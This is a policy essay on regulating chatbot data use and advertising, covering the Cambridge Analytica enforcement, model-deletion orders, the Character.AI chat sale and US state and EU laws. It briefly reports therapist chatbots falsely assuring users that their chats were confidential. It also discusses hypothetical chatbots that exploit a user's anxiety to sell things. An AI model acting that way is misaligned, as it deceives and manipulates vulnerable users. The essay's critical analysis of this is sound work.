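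A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to mislead. A practice is unfair, even if nobody lied, if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Against Cambridge Analytica, the FTC alleged only deception.

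### The quiz

Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint, so the agency treated the facts it had alleged as established. Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips set out those facts for all five commissioners in the November 2019 *Opinion of the Commission*.

In late 2013 or early 2014, Cambridge Analytica learned of research at the University of Cambridge on predicting people's Big Five personality scores from the Facebook pages they had liked. Liking George W. Bush, hip-hop and the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days*, for example, could point to a conservative and conventional personality. The researchers thought their algorithm could judge someone's personality better than the person's spouse could. The firm wanted to sell this kind of profiling to American political campaigns, and Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the university, agreed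 to build it.

Kogan was useful partly because he already had a Facebook app. Facebook used to let apps collect data from their users and those users' friends. It ended this for new apps in April 2014 but gave existing apps another year, so Kogan repurposed his old app as a personality quiz.

That summer the survey company Qualtrics recruited Americans in four waves and paid them a few dollars each to answer questions and share their Facebook data. Kogan trained his algorithm on their answers and likes, then used it to score their friends. He generally wanted at least ten likes before trusting a score. His company matched the scores to voter records, first in 11 states, and later supplied data and more limited personality analyses for the other 39. Cambridge Analytica and its British affiliate SCL Elections paid more than $500,000 for the work. They also added survey questions about national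 security, which interested one of their clients.

Half the participants at first refused to share their Facebook data. The team then added a line promising that the app "will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". But the app collected each participant's Facebook User ID, which links to a named profile.

The app took data on 250,000 to 270,000 users in the United States and 50 to 65 million of their friends, including at least 30 million identifiable Americans. On average, each person who took the quiz exposed about 200 others. Facebook estimated that the firm may have received data on up to 87 million people worldwide.

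As UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham enforced data protection law and investigated how well the scores worked. She reported to a parliamentary committee in October 2020, after her staff had examined about 700 terabytes of seized material. She found that the firm's models had some success in predicting traits of the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. The methods were mostly well known and used widely available software. SCL staff had doubted the results and worried that the company's marketing overstated what it could do. Its claim to have 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults also seemed exaggerated.

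Denham's findings concern the accuracy of the scores, not whether matched messages persuade anyone, but they suggest that the firm's own sales pitch contributed to the public fear of 2018. The authorities punished the collection of the data, which was real however poor the scores were.

### What the authorities punished

Only one of the FTC's three counts concerned the quiz, and it was based entirely on the line about names. The other two concerned Privacy Shield, a scheme for moving personal data from the EU to the United States. Cambridge Analytica claimed to be a member after its membership had lapsed, and claimed to be following the scheme's rules.

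The FTC's deception finding against Cambridge Analytica covered only the people who had seen the quiz's false promise. Their tens of millions of friends saw no promise from the quiz, so Cambridge Analytica had not lied to them. The deception case on the friends' behalf was against Facebook, which had told users that they could control who saw their information. According to the FTC (2019), Facebook shared users' data with their friends' apps even when those users had chosen its most restrictive sharing settings, unless they also found a separate page for apps and opted out there.

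Since settling with the FTC in 2012, Facebook had been under an order not to misrepresent its privacy controls. That order allowed the FTC to fine Facebook, because the agency generally can't fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking an order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue and by far the largest privacy penalty at the time.

| Who acted | Against whom | Ground | Outcome |
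|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | False statements about the quiz and Privacy Shield | Order to delete the data and everything derived from it |
| FTC, 2019 | Kogan and Alexander Nix, the firm's chief executive | The same false statement about the quiz | Settlements with similar deletion duties |
| FTC, 2019 | Facebook | Misleading users about their privacy controls, in breach of the 2012 order | $5 billion and a new 20-year order |
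| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 2019 | Facebook | Telling investors that misuse of data was a possibility when it knew it had happened | $100 million |
| UK Information Commissioner, 2018 | Facebook | Unfair processing and poor safeguards | £500,000; Facebook paid in 2019 without admitting liability |
| Users' class action in the US, settled 2022 | Meta | Sharing users' data without permission | $725 million, without admitting wrongdoing |
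| Australian Information Commissioner, settled 2024 | Meta | Disclosing data for a purpose users hadn't agreed to, and poor safeguards | A$50 million payment programme, without admitting liability |
| Canadian Privacy Commissioner, appeal ruling 2024 | Facebook | No meaningful consent, and poor safeguards | Appeal court found a breach; Facebook sought a Supreme Court appeal |

None of these authorities ruled that choosing a message to suit someone's personality was illegal. If Kogan had asked every person for permission and told the truth, the scoring and the voter matching could have gone ahead.

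The Facebook order mostly governed how the company ran itself. It required an independent privacy committee on the board, reviews of new products before launch, and regular certifications from Mark Zuckerberg, who could face criminal penalties for false ones. Its one clear limit on data use was a ban on targeting ads with phone numbers that people had supplied for account security. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, including Rohit Chopra, who objected that it did not change the company's advertising methods or the incentives behind them. Protti, writing for Facebook when a federal court approved the deal in April 2020, said in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* that it went beyond anything American law required. He was probably right. The FTC got these duties by bargaining with a company that had broken an earlier order, and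 other companies don't owe them.

### Deleting the algorithm

Regulators have reused the remedy more than any other part of the Cambridge Analytica case. The FTC's *Final Order* gave the firm ten days to destroy the quiz data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", derived even partly from it. The firm also had to name, under penalty of perjury, everyone it had shared the data with, and could never again benefit from any of it. The order runs until at least November 2039.

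This remedy, usually called model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement, exists because data can be worth more once a company has built a model from them. If the FTC had ordered the firm to delete only the likes, the firm could have kept the weights in its formula and continued scoring new people. A fine leaves the same problem, because a company that keeps a profitable model can earn the money back.

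The order had little practical effect in this case. Facebook had demanded in December 2015 that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's affiliates delete the data, and Kogan and SCL Elections had certified that they had. Yet the FTC found in 2019 that other people or companies still held the data or models built on them. By then the firm was bankrupt and had stopped working for campaigns.

Later orders applied to companies that were still in business. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had to destroy face-recognition models built from its customers' photos. The FTC had accused it of misleading customers about when it used face recognition and of keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy models built on data from children under 13 who had used a weight-loss app without proper parental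 consent. Avast, which sold browsing histories while advertising its software as protection against tracking, received a similar order in 2024.

In December 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete photographs of its customers and the algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid's shops had used face recognition that wrongly flagged people as shoplifters, which the FTC called unfair. Model deletion therefore doesn't require deception, and a regulator could in principle apply it to an AI company whose product injured people without misleading them.

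The models in these cases were specialised, and their owners could replace them. A general chatbot is a harder case because an order to destroy anything that came "in part" from unlawful data would, read literally, cover a language model trained on trillions of words even if only a few thousand of them came from conversations the company should not have kept. A court would probably find that excessive, and a regulator that expected to lose might never ask for it. A narrower order could cover only the later rounds of training that used the conversations, and the company could start again from an earlier version of the model.

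Model deletion also does little to prevent live inference, because a chatbot's ability to detect that a user is anxious comes mostly from ordinary writing rather than unlawfully collected data.

### A rule built on promises

The best argument for punishing deception is that the law already exists and doesn't depend on anyone defining psychographic targeting. The FTC has to establish what the company told people and whether it was true, which are familiar questions for a court. Nobody has to decide whether "responds well to reassurance" is health data, or whether a chatbot reply is an advertisement. The law covers products nobody had thought of when Congress wrote it, and it lets companies offer personalisation that people want, provided they are honest about it.

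The quiz shows that honesty can also matter commercially. Half the participants refused until they read a false promise, so the promise was valuable to the firm. If companies must describe their data practices truthfully, some will find that the truth puts customers off and will change those practices.

A company can often avoid liability by disclosing, even though disclosure to one person does nothing for the others whose data she can share. Suppose the quiz had dropped its false promise and half the participants had still agreed to share their data. The FTC would have had no case over the quiz, but the firm would still have gathered data on 25 to 32 million of their friends, assuming about 200 friends each and no overlap.

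A trial court in Washington, D.C., reached a similar result in 2023. The judge ruled for Facebook in the city attorney general's suit over Cambridge Analytica, partly because the company's policies had told users that apps could receive information from their friends. The city appealed, and a trial ruling binds no other court, but the reasoning illustrates how disclosure can defeat a deception claim. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal took a much stricter view of the same facts in 2024. Canadian law requires meaningful consent, and the court did not accept that users could give it through long policies few people read, or through a quiz someone else took.

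The FTC's power over unfair practices could fill some of this gap, since disclosure doesn't excuse a company for injuring people who couldn't reasonably avoid it. But the agency has to show that the injury is substantial. If a chatbot's well-judged reassurance leads someone to buy a $40 course she didn't need, the loss is small and she could have said no. Many such sales might add up to substantial injury, but the agency would first have to find them.

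### The FTC and chatbots

How deception law applies to a chatbot depends mostly on what the company has told users. OpenAI has told users that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If it secretly let sponsors shape those answers, as in case 3, the FTC could act on that statement under existing law. Meta openly tells people that their conversations with Meta AI influence the advertisements they see, which is case 1, so there is little to call deceptive. In case 4, where the assistant adapts its own persuasion to a user's traits, companies have usually made no promise either way.

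In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain within 45 days how they run AI companions. The *Order to File a Special Report* rested on a resolution covering "Advertising, Safety, and Data Handling Practices". The FTC can demand such reports for a general study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. By October 2026 it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives as well. The subpoenas reportedly covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC had not announced a finding against either company.

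Enforcement of this kind depends heavily on who runs the agency. The FTC can reopen or set aside its own orders if it thinks the public interest requires it, and it did so for Rytr, an AI writing service, as JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* describes. The agency's leadership had changed since it imposed that order, with no change in the law on deception.

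### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to invented characters, some of them presented as therapists or doctors. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put the app up for sale, along with conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of which were registered to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the chats came with users' IP addresses and with risk scores the company had assigned to people it flagged. A campaign in 2014 had to guess from Facebook likes who was anxious, but these users had described their self-harm and eating disorders in their own words.

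American law has dealt with bankrupt companies' privacy promises before. In 2000 the FTC sued Toysmart, an online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' data and then tried to sell that data when it failed. Congress later changed bankruptcy law so that a company whose privacy policy forbids such transfers may sell personal data only if the sale fits the policy, or if a court approves it after an independent privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise. *Chrome Holding Co* (2025), which allowed the sale of the genetic testing company 23andMe, dealt with which version of the policy counted and how far bankruptcy law overrides state limits on transfers.

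Character.AI's policy made conflicting promises. It told users that "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026), but it also allowed transfers if the company changed hands. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had revised it on 1 July, while it was already looking for a buyer.

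The characters' replies were much less ambiguous. They told users who asked about privacy that their chats were confidential, and Rijo (2026) reports in *What the therapist bot heard* that all five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters a researcher tested gave her this assurance. Companies normally have lawyers check their promises, but a chatbot can produce new ones in every conversation. If those promises count as the company's own statements, deception law could cover much of what chatbots tell people about themselves. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a passenger about refunds, but that was a small claim about a fare.

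*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the draft contract at first left out all nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia. On 14 November the company named an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had existed for one day. Its $10 million offer did not bind the buyer to the existing privacy policy or restrict resale, and the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) warned that a buyer could ignore requests to delete data. An analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that the old policy would still bind a new owner until users agreed to change it. This disagreement is a good reason to write the limits into the contract.

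Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of personal information, especially minors' chats, and that the app could not change hands without the safeguards that state chatbot laws require. The court had already ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman. She and the Justice Department's bankruptcy office had also opposed the choice of opening bidder, but they withdrew their objections once the company named its backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

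Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney paid $20 million for a separate licence that covers some of the technology but not the chats. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that adults' chats would move to the buyer so that adults could keep using their accounts, but that under-18 users' accounts and data would not. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

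By excluding minors, the company conceded one of the main things the states had asked for. The exclusion protects only users the company knows to be minors, so the buyer may still receive the chats of a fifteen-year-old who gave a false birth date. For adults, the company said the buyer was committed to high privacy standards, but it announced no binding limit on using their chats to choose advertisements.

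The sale terms Character.AI announced in December exclude minors' accounts and data but include its AI models. The company has said that it trains them on users' conversations, and Kentucky's attorney general alleges that these included minors' emotional disclosures (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The states asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data, citing the Everalbum and Kurbo orders. The company told the buyer that it had kept records of where the training data came from, and Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until someone has checked them.

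## Opt-outs and chatbot statutes: the approach of US states

American states have gone further than Congress. In June 2018, three months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, California passed the country's first general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), and its drafters named the firm in the bill's findings. About twenty states now have general privacy laws. They cover most large companies, but for ordinary data they mainly give people rights they have to exercise themselves, such as asking to see their data or opting out of targeted advertising. Since 2025, states have also passed laws about chatbots. These impose duties on companies whether or not users make a request, but they cover fewer products and mostly protect minors.

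### The right to see an inference

California's definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws from other data "to create a profile about a consumer" reflecting the person's "preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". A neuroticism score computed from Facebook likes clearly qualifies. The GDPR also covers such a score, but only through its general definition of personal data.

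It was less clear whether Californians could see such a score. The CCPA gives them a right to know what a business has "collected" about them, and a company could argue that this didn't cover inferences it had made itself. Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected that argument in a formal opinion in March 2022. In his view, a business must disclose any inference that it drew from the kinds of information the law lists and used to build a profile of the person, even if the underlying facts came from public records that the business wouldn't have to disclose. Under the opinion, working out a customer's full postcode to make a delivery doesn't count as building a profile. A business can still protect trade secrets, such as the formula behind a score, but it must justify withholding the score itself. Courts don't have to follow an attorney general's opinion, though they usually give it weight.

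If a chatbot company keeps a note that a Californian user responds well to reassurance, she can ask to see it. But she has to think to ask, and seeing the note doesn't stop the company from using it. She may not be able to have it deleted either, because the right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and the company could argue that the note is its own conclusion.

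According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*, the content of chats will almost always count as personal information under general privacy laws unless the company has properly anonymised it.

### What the opt-outs leave out

Virginia passed its privacy law in 2021, and most states that passed one later copied its structure. Virginians can tell a company to stop selling their data, to stop using the data for targeted advertising, and to stop some kinds of profiling. The law defines profiling about as broadly as the GDPR does. But the profiling opt-out covers only profiling "in furtherance of decisions that produce legal or similarly significant effects", such as decisions about loans, housing or jobs. A chatbot that infers that a user is anxious and words its pitch for a spreadsheet course to suit her may well be profiling her. She can't opt out,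 because the pitch is not a decision of that kind.

Targeted advertising means choosing advertisements with data about a person's activities over time on websites and apps that have no connection with the company. Virginia's definition then excludes advertisements that depend on any of the following:

- "activities within a controller's own websites or online applications"
- "the context of a consumer's current search query", or of a visit to a website or app
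- a request by the consumer "for information or feedback", if the advertisement responds to it

These exclusions were sensible for the web of 2021. Lawmakers wanted to stop companies following people from site to site, not to stop a bookshop recommending a novel to a regular customer or a search engine showing plumbers to someone who searches for help with a leak. But a chatbot company can do nearly everything an advertiser wants within the exclusions. When Meta uses conversations with its assistant to choose Instagram advertisements (case 1), everything happens on Meta's own services. An advertisement beside an answer (case 2) depends on the current conversation, which is very close to a search query. A sponsored recommendation inside an answer (case 3) responds to a request for information, and an assistant with no sponsor (case 4) isn't advertising at all. A Virginian who has used every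 available opt-out might still encounter all four.

California's definition is slightly wider. It depends on whether the data came from a "distinctly-branded" service, so an Instagram advertisement chosen from Meta AI chats might count even though one company owns both. But the opt-out applies to a company sharing personal data with third parties for such advertising, and Meta does not need to involve a third party. In draft rules on automated decisions, California's privacy agency considered an opt-out that would have covered a company's own behavioural advertising, but it dropped the idea in 2025.

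The CCPA has a more promising rule that doesn't depend on anyone opting out. A business may use data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected them, or to another purpose compatible with the context in which it collected them. In 2025 the attorney general relied partly on this rule in a $1.55 million settlement with Healthline, a health information site that had given advertisers the titles of articles people were reading, some of which suggested a diagnosis. Someone who tells a chatbot about her failing marriage could make a similar complaint if that information were used to show her advertisements for divorce lawyers in another app. Her complaint would be weaker if the company had told her in advance that chats affect advertisements, as Meta does.

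### Sensitive data and minors

Most states with a Virginia-style law require companies to get consent before using sensitive data. California instead gives people a right to limit how businesses use it. The states' lists of sensitive data are much like the one in Article 9 of the GDPR, often with immigration status added, and they too leave out personality and mood. Virginia's list is especially narrow on health, covering only a "diagnosis".

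Colorado's regulations address inferences more carefully than most states' do. They require consent for a "sensitive data inference", meaning a conclusion that a company uses to indicate someone's religion, health condition, sexual orientation or another sensitive trait. A company doesn't need consent for people over 13 if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and the company uses the inference for nothing else, doesn't pass it on, and deletes everything within 24 hours. A chatbot that noticed signs of depression and answered gently would have a good chance of meeting these conditions. If the company kept the observation to help choose advertisements, it would need consent.

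Maryland's law, which has applied to data processing since April 2026, is the strictest on sensitive data. A company may collect or use sensitive data only where strictly necessary for a product or service the person requested, and it may not sell such data. Consent doesn't lift either restriction. A chatbot company could therefore use a Marylander's account of her depression to answer her, but not to choose an advertisement. The rule largely resembles the EU's ban on targeting with sensitive data, but it isn't limited to online platforms.

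Maryland also bans targeted advertising to anyone the company "knew or should have known" is under 18. That standard is stricter than the EU's "reasonable certainty", since a platform can breach it by ignoring obvious evidence of a user's age. But the ban uses the usual definition of targeted advertising, including its exclusions, so a chatbot could still show a fifteen-year-old an advertisement chosen from what she had just typed.

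### Utah's clause on advertisements

Utah was the first state to deal with this directly. Its HB 452, in force since 7 May 2025, applies to mental health chatbots. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) forbids the supplier of such a chatbot to use what a Utah user types or says to it to do any of three things:

- "determine whether to display an advertisement for a product or service" to that user, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself
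- "determine a product, service, or category of product or service, to advertise" to that user
- "customize how an advertisement is presented" to that user

Of the provisions in these laws, the ban on customising comes closest to the definition of psychographic targeting, because it covers how a message is presented as well as who sees it. It doesn't mention personality or emotion, so an investigator only has to show that the advertising software used the conversation, not that anyone inferred anxiety from it. The ban applies even if the user consents.

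Utah's simple rule also bans harmless contextual advertising in these products. If a user mentions that she can't sleep, the app can't show her an advertisement for earplugs chosen on that basis. This seems reasonable for a therapy app, because almost anything a person says to one may be sensitive. The rule would be much harder to defend for a general assistant whose users often want to buy something.

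The exception for the chatbot's own advertisements looks like a mistake. It covers only the decision whether to show an advertisement, so an app could not use what a user had said to tailor the wording of an offer. But it could wait until she sounded desperate and then offer her its premium plan. Choosing that moment is also exploitation, and the seller is better placed to do it than any outside advertiser.

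HB 452 also bars the supplier from selling or sharing users' input. It makes exceptions for health information that a health care provider requests with the user's consent, that goes to a health plan at the user's request, or that a contractor needs to help run the service, but not for the sale of the company. If such a rule had covered Character.AI's therapist characters nationwide, the states that objected to the bankruptcy sale could have cited a specific prohibition, though a court would still have had to decide whether the buyer of a whole business is a "third party".

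The law covers only chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those a person would have with a therapist. A chatbot also qualifies only if its supplier presents it as able to help with mental health or a reasonable person would believe that it can. A general assistant that many people use in this way might or might not qualify. Utah can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation, but the chapter gives users no right to sue. The advertising clause was still in the Utah Code (2026).

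### California's first chatbot law and its replacement

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It regulates companion chatbots, defined as systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) lists SB 243's main duties. Platforms must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks, and keep sexually explicit material from them. SB 243 does not restrict advertising, profiling or the use of chat logs.

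In an analysis of a related bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) observed that companion chatbots "generally glean and track the intimate details and preferences" of their users. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, addresses this practice for minors. The law is usually called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The Senate passed it by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it.

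The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, replaces SB 243's rules for minors. From 1 July 2027, a company that lets under-18s use its companion chatbot may not sell personal information gathered through the chatbot. It may use or share that information only to provide a service the child requested, to protect safety and security, or to meet legal obligations. This should stop case 1 for minors, because a photo-sharing app doesn't need a teenager's chats to show her photographs.

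Inside a chat, the company may not target advertising at a child "using personal information about the child in a conversational chat with the child". It may show her clearly labelled, age-appropriate contextual advertisements, chosen using only her age, her rough location, her device, and anything in the session that relates to her "expressed interest in goods or services". It may not use any of this information to profile her.

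Suppose the person choosing between two spreadsheet courses were sixteen. The company could show her an advertisement for a course because she has expressed an interest in courses. Her rechecking of the email and her worry about colleagues are not interests in goods or services, so the company shouldn't use them to pick the version promising that nobody will laugh at her. The drafters expressed the distinction in case 2 between contextual advertising and psychographic targeting without defining personality. A company could still try to evade the rule by arguing that her comment that the beginners' course felt "safer" relates to her interest in the course. The state's best answer would be the ban on profiling.

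The law is least clear about sponsored recommendations. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots facilitating advertisements that break these rules, but this duty doesn't cover product recommendations that a user explicitly requests. If a teenager asks which course to take and the chatbot recommends a sponsor's course, the company might claim that exemption. The labelling duty has no such exception, so a paid recommendation would probably still need a label.

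SB 1119 also limits what a chatbot can carry from one conversation to the next. Companies must turn off persistent memory for minors by default, and only a parent can turn it on. For users aged 16 and 17, a company may store old conversations for them to continue, provided it doesn't use them to build durable profiles. A chatbot may still draw inferences during a session. The other defaults, meant to prevent overuse, also limit how long it can do so by capping use at one hour per session and two hours per day.

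SB 1119 improves on both SB 243, the earlier California statute, and the EU's rules in how companies learn who is a minor. SB 243's duties to minors began only when a company knew the user's age. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that under SB 1119, companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Apps will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system, which depends on the age entered when the phone is set up, so a fifteen-year-old who sets up her own phone can still lie. For browsers, the state's proposed standard rejects a user's own declaration of age. A company that would rather not check ages could end up extending the advertising limits to adults as well.

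Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over the crisis protocols, default settings and harmful outputs, but not directly over the limits on data. They could also sue if a company failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful advertisements in chats, but only for actual harm, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Independent auditors will start checking compliance with the data rules by 2029. Companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, which probably includes most firms whose main product is a companion app.

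SB 1119 was one of 13 bills on children and technology that Newsom signed that day. The package also restricts targeted advertising to children more generally and the use of pupils' data in AI systems, according to TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026). Another of the bills, AB 1709, stops social media companies offering under-16s feeds built from their history and profile. Meta objected that it also uses personalisation to give teenagers age-appropriate content, as the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) reports. This is a fair point, since a feed that uses no information about a user can't be adjusted for her age. The objection is weaker against SB 1119, which lets companies use a child's age.

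### The other chatbot laws

By June 2026, 11 states had passed laws on consumer chatbots: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a common structure. All users get disclosures that they are talking to AI and safeguards against self-harm, while minors also get protection from sexual content and some manipulative techniques. This structure does not include limits on advertising or chat logs, though an individual state may have added one.

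| Law | Takes effect | Main subject | Advertising limits | Profiling limits | Limits on chat logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | 7 May 2025 | Mental health chatbots | Yes | No separate rule | Yes, on sale and sharing |
| New York S-3008C | 5 November 2025 | AI companions | No | No | No |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbots | No | No | No |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | 1 July 2026 | AI posing as a mental health professional | No | No | No |
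| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Companion chatbots | No | No | No |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Companion chatbots | No | No | No |
| California SB 1119 | 1 January 2027; data and advertising limits from 1 July 2027 | Minors using companion chatbots | Yes, for minors | Partly, for minors | Yes, for minors |
| Idaho SB 1297 | 1 July 2027 | Conversational AI | No | No | No |
| Nebraska LB 525 | 1 July 2027 | Conversational AI | No | No | No |

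Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's summary, is the source for the dates for all states except California and Utah, and for what the Idaho, Nebraska and Tennessee laws require. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* compares the Oregon and Washington laws with SB 243 in detail. It lists no advertising limits in any of the three and calls the limits in SB 1119, then still a bill, "novel". Washington's law does ban several manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged, but that ban limits conduct rather than data.

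Other legislatures have considered limits on chat data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) cites a Utah bill, HB 438, that would have restricted the use of minors' data for advertising and AI training, and a Maryland bill, SB 827, with limits on collecting, sharing or selling what people type to chatbots. Neither state was among the 11 in June. The People-First Chatbot Bill, a model text for state legislatures, instead limits what companies may do with inferences.

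### The case for leaving it to the states

States can act quickly. By comparison, the European Commission proposed its political advertising law in November 2021, and the law did not apply in full until almost four years later. Utah's ban on using conversations to customise advertisements was in force nine months before OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. California passed a chatbot law, found that its provisions on minors did too little, and replaced them within a year. Congress has passed nothing comparable in the same period.

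State laws are also specific. An engineer can tell from Utah's clause what the advertising software must not read, and can test for compliance before release. California's list of four permitted kinds of information is nearly as clear. But engineers can't be sure what a general duty to be fair, or a ban on "manipulation", requires until a court rules.

A third argument is that nobody yet knows which rule works. Utah bars any use of the conversation for advertising, California allows advertisements that match a child's stated interests, and Maryland restricts sensitive data in every product. If Utah's therapy apps disappear because they can't cover their costs, or California's companies find a way around the word "interest", other states can avoid the same mistake. A single federal law passed in 2025 would probably have copied SB 243, which had no rules on advertising.

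Companies also do not necessarily face fifty incompatible regimes. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age-estimation methods to satisfy California and Colorado. The West Coast comparison suggests that some companies may adopt the strictest state's rule for everyone, because it is easier to show Washington's hourly reminders to all users than only to minors. The laws also draw support from both parties. Of the bills the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking in early 2026, Democrats had introduced 53% and Republicans 46%.

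SB 1119's limits on data don't apply until July 2027, and the first audits may come as late as 2029. A federal law could override state rules before they produce any results.

### Who falls outside

States do differ in how they define a chatbot. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover publicly available AI services that mainly simulate human conversation. California and Washington cover systems capable of sustaining a human-like relationship, so the law can apply to a tutoring tool that nobody uses for company. In Oregon and New York, coverage depends on how the system actually behaves, for example whether it remembers users and starts conversations about their feelings. ChatGPT is clearly covered in Nebraska and very probably in California, but whether it is covered in Oregon could change when OpenAI changes a feature. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026)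 counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, so the number of definitions is likely to grow.

A larger problem is that the good rules protect so few people. The woman with the spreadsheet courses is an adult using a general assistant. Utah's clause doesn't cover her unless her assistant could be taken for a therapist, and SB 1119's advertising limits don't cover her unless the company chooses to apply them to everyone. In most states her protection is an opt-out whose exclusions describe a chatbot almost exactly. Lawmakers had good reasons to start with minors, since the worst known harms happened to them and the bills could pass, but anxious adults are persuadable too.

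Even where opt-outs apply, hardly anyone uses them. In *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020), the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found that only 0.23% of American advertising impressions went to people who had opted out through the advertising industry's own scheme. That scheme was voluntary and obscure, so more people should use the statutory opt-outs. From January 2027, California will also require browsers to offer a single setting that sends an opt-out signal to every site, which removes most of the effort. But the signal opts users out of having their data sold or shared, and a company can sell advertisements beside its own chatbot's answers without doing either.

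## Banning manipulation whatever data it uses

The fear behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal was that a stranger could learn what frightened people and use it to sway their votes. Consent forms and opt-outs restrict the collection of that information, while a conduct rule forbids the manipulation itself, whether it relies on a purchased list or a remark the person has just typed.

Chatbots strengthen the case for banning manipulation whatever data it uses. If a woman is worried about choosing between two spreadsheet courses, a chatbot could use that worry to reassure her or to frighten her into buying the more expensive one, and a rule about data can't easily separate the two uses. Some manipulation needs no personal data, as when a companion app tells every user who leaves how lonely the app will be. A company also can't escape a rule against manipulation by renaming a neuroticism score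 "responds well to reassurance", or by disclosing the practice in a policy few people read, though such disclosure can defeat a claim of deception.

Conduct rules also stay useful as technology changes. The EU's main law on unfair selling dates from 2005, and it already covers chatbots that sell things. The drawback is that somebody has to prove that a particular influence was manipulation, and the EU's AI Act requires a great deal of proof.

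### The AI Act's two bans

Article 5 of the AI Act (2024) lists uses of AI that are illegal throughout the EU, and it has applied since 2 February 2025. Two of its bans concern manipulation. Under Article 5(1)(a), an authority has to establish four things about an AI system:

1. It uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
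2. The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore takes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain each element at length. They aren't binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

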